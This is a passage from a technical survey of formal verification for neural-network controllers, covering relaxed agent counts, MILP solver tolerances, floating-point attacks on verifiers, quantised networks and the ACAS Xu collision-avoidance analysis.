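Scaling still works for rules that depend on nobody doing something, since zero guards multiplied by six is still zero guards. But "somebody guards" and "nobody guards" lead to different equations, so a single linear program can't cover both. If a 0–1 variable for the choice takes the value 1/2, a resting agent's health changes by −1, the average of +1 and −3, which is impossible for a team of any size.

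The verifier can solve a separate linear program for each pattern of guarded and unguarded steps, but there are 2ᵏ patterns over k steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, reachability can be undecidable. *Decidability and Complexity of Decision Problems for Affine Continuous VASS* (2024) proves this for systems that combine real-valued counts, a discrete control state, and tests for whether a count is zero.

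### Safety proofs with fractional agents

A run with fractional agents may not match any real run, but if fractional agents can't reach a bad state, real ones can't either. Blondin, Finkel and colleagues used this to check concurrent programs, among other systems, in *Approaching the Coverability Problem Continuously* (2015). In a concurrent program, the agents are threads, and a typical bad state has at least two threads in a section of code meant for one at a time. New threads can start while the program runs, so their number may be unlimited.

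The benchmarks included 115 safe systems. The state equation alone proved 83 of them safe, and adding Fraca and Haddad's two conditions on order raised this to 101. The full tool, QCover, proved 105 with a limit of 2,000 seconds per system. It searches backwards from the bad states and discards any configuration that fractional agents couldn't reach, which removed 56% of the candidates on average. The best competing tool proved 95.

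QCover did less well on the 61 unsafe systems, as one would expect from a relaxation. It found 37 violations, while another tool found 59.

Requiring whole-number counts seems to make little difference on these benchmarks. Balasubramanian, Hague and colleagues describe an earlier tool that proved 94 of the 115 systems safe with fractional counts. With whole numbers, it proved only two more and took longer. The conditions on order made a bigger difference in Blondin and colleagues' tests. However, *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (2016) argues that once a preprocessing step has simplified the net, these conditions add almost nothing and take noticeable time to check.

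### Two-thirds of a guard

The guarding game shows what this relaxation loses and what it can prove. Kouvaros and colleagues didn't relax the number of agents, so the calculations below are not theirs. These calculations are again based on the assumption that the network volunteers at a health of 3 or 4.

The variables are the numbers of agents at each health level. In a guarded step, the agents at each level split into guards, who lose 2 health, and resters, who gain 1 or stay at 4 if they are already there. Linear equations describe these changes. If the variables can be fractions, a team of two can be divided into three groups of two-thirds of an agent that take turns guarding.

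| After step | Health 1 | Health 2 | Health 3 | Health 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Step 5 gives the same numbers as step 2, so the rotation can continue forever without any agent dying. Two real agents can't get past the second step, but multiplying the table by 3 gives six agents in three pairs, who can carry out the rotation.

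The relaxation can't find the emergence threshold of 3 because its equations depend only on proportions, so it gives the same answer whether there are one, two or a hundred agents. It correctly shows that some team can survive, but finding the smallest such team requires restricting the agent counts to whole numbers.

It can, however, prove that something is impossible for every team size at once. Suppose a colony of N agents wants at least half its members on guard at every step. If g agents guard, the colony's total health changes by at most

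−2g + (N − g) = N − 3g

which is at most −N/2 when g is at least N/2. The total starts at 3N, and it must be at least N if everyone is alive. It can therefore fall by N/2 at most four times, so no colony of any size can keep half its members on guard for five steps without a death. The proof uses only linear inequalities in the counts, and N could be any positive number.

### Real-valued counts and neural policies

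This calculation can use a table in place of the neural network. The network has one input with five possible values, so running it once on each value shows exactly when an agent volunteers. A policy that takes in a continuous position or speed has infinitely many possible inputs, so the count equations would need a variable for each.

No published method seems to combine real-valued agent counts with neural policies of that kind. Hosseini and colleagues verify neural agents with continuous states, but the number of agents is fixed. Kouvaros and colleagues allow any number of agents, but they keep the MILPs exact and record only which states are occupied. In their conclusion, they plan to extend the method to agents that act one at a time and to properties about strategies, but don't mention relaxing the counts.

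The two techniques could probably work together. A verifier could divide an agent's state space into cells, use bound propagation to find which cells an agent in each cell might enter next, and treat the cells as the states in the count equations. The permitted moves would include every real one, so a proof that no fractional team can reach a bad configuration would hold for every number of agents. But if a fractional team can reach one, it would no longer follow by scaling that a large enough real team can too, because loose bounds on the network may permit moves between cells that no agent can make.

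## Rounding, solver tolerances and the deployed system

The proofs so far assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. The verifier rounds while searching for a proof, and the controller rounds when computing an action, often in a different way. A verifier can therefore reach a wrong conclusion about the real-valued system, or a correct one that doesn't hold for the deployed program.

### Nearly whole numbers

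A MILP solver accepts a value for a 0–1 variable if it is within an integrality tolerance, often 10⁻⁵, of 0 or 1. In the big-M encoding, an unstable neuron's output satisfies z ≤ uδ, where u is the neuron's upper bound and δ = 0 means the neuron is off. If u = 10⁴ and the solver accepts δ = 10⁻⁵, a neuron that counts as off can still output 10⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1. With u = 10 it could output only 0.0001, so the tight bounds that improve the relaxation also limit this error.

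Solvers also tolerate small violations of the inequalities. Both tolerances enlarge the set of solutions, as a relaxation does, so by themselves they can cause a false alarm but not a false safety proof.

Running the network on the solver's counterexample shows whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the verifier must return "unknown" rather than "safe", because solvers often stop at the first solution they find and a genuine counterexample may exist elsewhere.

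### Errors that cause false proofs

False proofs come from errors that remove real runs or make a bound too optimistic. One such error is reading the wrong number from the solver. When maximising, a MILP solver tracks the best solution it has found and an upper bound on all solutions, and it stops when the two are close. Suppose the bad states begin at 5, the best solution is 4.9999 and the upper bound is 5.0003. Safety isn't proved, because that would require an upper bound below 5. A tool that compares the best solution with 5 would wrongly report that the system is safe.

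Ordinary computer arithmetic can also lose information. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant decimal digits. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 2020, it gets 2020.

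They used this effect to build a small network that misleads a verifier. For half of the network's inputs, one neuron computes

ω − ω + 1

where ω is a very large weight, such as 10¹⁷. The true value is 1, which switches the network to a different answer. Near 10¹⁷, consecutive 64-bit numbers are 16 apart. If the solver adds the 1 before the two large terms cancel, the 1 disappears and the switch never seems to turn on.

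Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP, on 8,500 such networks with each of three solvers. It missed the violation in every network with all three. They then added the switch to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that brightening one corner pixel changed the predicted digit. This change was allowed for every image, so the true robust error was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

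The huge weights would make this network look suspicious, but spreading them over 20 or 50 layers hid them, and the attack worked almost as well. A simple defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The large terms then no longer cancel, so the switch either stays off or turns on by a wide margin. In a perturbed network where the switch still worked, the verifier detected the problem for 98.3% of test images. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images didn't change. Zombori and colleagues offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect other attacks to exist.

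Here the verifier was wrong about the real-valued network. The rounding error can also occur in the deployed program. If the program adds the 1 too early, the neuron's value is 1 in real arithmetic but 0 in the program. A more precise solver wouldn't help, because even a verifier with perfect real arithmetic would prove something about the real-valued network, not the program that runs. The order of additions can also vary between runs on parallel hardware, so a proof about the program has to cover every possible order.

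### False proofs for ordinarily built networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false proofs without tampering with the network. They trained two small image classifiers to resist attacks, then searched for images on which MIPVerify was wrong. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, and used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the classifier closest to an error. They then made random adjustments of around 10⁻⁷ to the changed image's pixels until the actual program misclassified it.

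They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions (weighted sums over small patches of the image). In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. Since they chose borderline images, we can't infer from this result how often a typical proof is wrong.

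A loose relaxation gives some protection against accidental rounding errors, but no guarantee. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the borderline versions, because the relaxation gap was larger than their margins. Jia and Rinard also built a network whose answer depended on a difference of 10⁻⁷, and CROWN wrongly certified it.

Rounding matters most for a controller that chooses among discrete actions, because a tiny error in a score can change the action from left to right. The case analysis for such controllers assumed that the chosen action has the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, the program may choose the action whose true score is slightly lower. To cover this, the verifier can replace the condition "score for right ≥ score for left" with

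score for right ≥ score for left − η

where η bounds the combined rounding error in the two scores. The cases then overlap slightly, which usually loosens the result very little.

### Rounding outwards

The most direct remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The computed range then always contains the exact one, so the verifier's own rounding can cause only false alarms.

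The verifier also has to allow for rounding in the controller. Suppose a neuron adds n products whose absolute values sum to at most S. Whatever the order of the additions, the rounding error is at most about

n × S × e

where e is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. With 100 inputs and S = 10, this is about 0.00006. The verifier can widen the neuron's range by that amount on each side before continuing.

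Jia and Rinard note that some bound propagation tools already account for rounding in this way. The resulting proofs hold only for programs that compute the sums as assumed, which excludes Winograd's algorithm, because it performs different operations, and hardware with less precise numbers, because its e is larger. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as solving problems over real arithmetic, so applying its answers to a deployed program requires an additional argument about rounding.

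### Checking a proof after the solver finishes

Another remedy is to let the solver round freely and check its answer afterwards. For an LP, this means checking the dual weights, which don't need to satisfy the dual equations exactly as long as they are non-negative and every variable has known limits.

The two-neuron controller provides a small example. The aim is to bound the next state x − z₁ + z₂ from above, with x in [−1, 1] and z₁ in [0, 1]. The exact proof gives weight 1/2 to each of z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ x, and weight 1 to z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Suppose the solver returns 0.499 instead of 1/2 for the second constraint. The weighted constraints then give

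x − z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.001x − 0.001z₁

With exact weights, the last two terms would be zero. Here they add at most 0.001 in total, so the bound is 0.501 instead of 0.5. This still proves that the system avoids the bad states, which begin at 0.6. The check uses only multiplication and addition, so a short program can do it with exact fractions or outward rounding.

A branch-and-bound proof needs such a certificate for every case that the verifier discarded, and a check that the cases cover the whole input region. An independent checker can confirm both without a solver. It must also confirm that the constraints describe the right network, because otherwise a valid certificate proves nothing about the controller.

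The storage needed depends mainly on the number of pieces. If the certificate for each piece contains 100 numbers of 8 bytes, the 14,196 pieces in the smallest of the earlier Lyapunov proofs need about 11 megabytes, and the 2.7 billion pieces for the eight-variable quadrotor need about 2 terabytes. The checker could save this space by recomputing the bounds with outward rounding, but it would repeat much of the verifier's work.

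Solving the whole MILP in exact fractions would make certificates unnecessary, but Jia and Rinard doubt it would be fast enough. The neuron bounds in the encoding would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a program that runs the network in exact arithmetic, which standard deep learning libraries don't provide.

They also suggest making the network's arithmetic exact. Suppose every product in the network is a multiple of 0.001 and the computed sum is never wrong by more than 0.0004. Rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.001 then removes the error. The verifier's model of the network now matches the program, because both use the same grid of allowed values.

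### Quantised networks

Many deployed networks already use such a grid because it makes them smaller and faster. Quantisation replaces a trained network's real-valued weights and activations with integers, often of 8 bits or fewer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of integers, divides it by a power of two, rounds it down, and clips it to the permitted range.

A proof about a network may not hold after the network is quantised. Suppose a controller halves the state x at each step by subtracting x/2. Starting from 8, the state goes to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the quantised controller rounds x/2 down to a whole number, the state still goes to 4, 2 and 1, but then 0.5 rounds down to 0 and the state stays at 1. A proof that the original controller brings the state to at most 0.5 after four steps therefore does not apply to the quantised one.

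Linear relaxation can cover this kind of rounding. If t is the value before rounding and n the integer after it, then

t − 1 ≤ n ≤ t

Allowing n to be any real number in this range gives a sound relaxation. For the halving controller, the relaxation bounds the next state by x/2 + 1. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the state approaches 2 or less, compared with the true final value of 1.

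Exact analysis is harder because the graph of a quantised neuron is a staircase with up to 256 steps for 8 bits, whereas a ReLU has only two pieces. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, say this makes techniques based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Their method translates the network into logical formulas about individual bits. It first computes the range of each variable, so that it can use as few bits as possible and leave out variables whose values are already known. This and their other simplifications made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than with earlier tools for quantised networks.

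They also proved that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard, whereas finding a counterexample for a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete. The PSPACE-hardness result has limited bearing on deployed networks, because the proof uses integers with exponentially many bits. This is possible because the problem description gives only the number of bits, written in binary. If every integer has 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, so finding one is in NP, as it is for real-valued networks. The practical difficulty with 8-bit networks comes from the staircases.

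### An aircraft controller on a grid

A verifier can also round the inputs to a network without changing the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used this method to study a whole collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu. The system originally stored its advice in a large table, which 45 neural networks compressed by a factor of about 1,000. Once a second, one of the networks outputs an instruction to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or no instruction.

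Bak and Tran divided the possible states into cells and rounded each state to a fixed point in its cell before passing it to the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and running it once on each gives its exact output for every state. This needs no relaxation of the network, and the number of layers hardly matters. The method works only when there are few input variables, and here there were five: two relative positions, one heading and two speeds.

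Bak and Tran divided the possible collision states into 1,267,200 sets and worked backwards from each one. During a turn at a constant rate, the new positions and velocities are a linear function of the old ones, so the motion can be reversed exactly. The method computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks on the cells in that region. It keeps only the cells where the networks' advice matches the turn, then repeats the process from those. A set is safe if no earlier states remain. If the process reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, it has found a path to a collision.

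It found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran ran the original system without rounding from the same starting state, the aircraft also collided. In one of the collisions, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. For comparison, batches of 1.5 million random simulations found 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the altitude difference shrank over time, most batches found none.

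Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The quantised system then passed every check in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof would apply to a deployed system that included the same rounding step, but it doesn't show that the original system is safe at those speeds. Bak and Tran expect that adding the rounding step would usually make a controller perform only slightly worse.

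Even for the quantised system, the proof has gaps. To simplify the analysis, it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time. The method also uses linear programs to decide which cells a set overlaps. If the solver wrongly reports no overlap, the method could discard a real path to a collision. Bak and Tran say their method avoids the usual floating-point problems because it only runs the networks, but that reasoning doesn't cover the linear programs.

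### What no solver checks

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, pilots or autopilots that follow advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The collisions they found show that the system can fail even under these favourable conditions. The safety proof at high speed depends on the same assumptions and on the starting set, which doesn't include an intruder that the sensors first detect 5,000 feet away.

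A verifier takes the dynamics, the sensor error and the starting set as given. It can't tell whether they match the world, but it can prove safety for a whole range of possible errors. In a linear program, each component of a bounded disturbance, such as the ω in the plant that Everett and colleagues analysed, becomes a new variable with two constraints:

−dᵢ ≤ ωᵢ ≤ dᵢ

When the program maximises the next state in direction a, these variables raise the bound by |a₁|d₁ + |a₂|d₂ + …. This increase is exact for one step of a linear plant, because the real disturbance could have the same effect.

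Sensor noise loosens the bound further because it passes through the network. Take the two-neuron controller, but let it receive x + ν instead of x, where the noise ν is between −n and n. Let the next state be x + u + ω, with ω between −d and d. Since the controller outputs −(x + ν), the true next state is ω − ν, which is never larger than d + n in size. If x lies in [−r, r], the network's input now lies in [−(r + n), r + n], so the triangles are larger, and the LP's bound is

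r/2 + 1.5n + d

At each step, the disturbance adds d to the bound and the noise adds 1.5n. Over many steps, the bound converges to 3n + 2d. With n = d = 0.1, the LP proves that the state stays within 0.5, although the state's true limit is 0.2.

A disturbance can also represent an error in the model. In the pendulum equations, the torque changes the velocity by at most 0.3 per step. If the real motor may be up to 10% stronger or weaker than modeled, a disturbance of 0.03 in the velocity covers the difference. The same method can repair the pendulum proof that replaced the sine with a trained network. If the network's error is at most e over the relevant angles, a disturbance of 0.75e makes the proof cover the true equations.

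These disturbances allow more behaviors than the errors they represent. A weak motor is equally weak at every step, and its weakness has no effect when the torque is zero, but the disturbance can take its maximum value at any time and in either direction. A tighter model would use one unknown motor strength for the whole run, but the verifier would then have to relax the product of that strength and the torque.

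The remaining difficulty is to find limits that hold in practice. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position and heading from camera images. They measured the estimation errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose limits that contained a given share of them. With limits covering 99.68% of the errors, they could show that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits covering 99.7%, the same controller could leave the runway, though controllers with other settings remained safe. (They used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead of linear programs, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the grid's numerical error.)

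The limits cover 99.68% of the errors, but if each run used 100 images with independent errors, about 27% of runs would include at least one error outside the limits, and the proof wouldn't apply to them. Most of those runs might still be safe, since a single bad estimate may do little harm. However, errors in consecutive images are probably related, so several bad estimates could occur in a row. Cameras on real runways may also produce larger errors than the simulator did.
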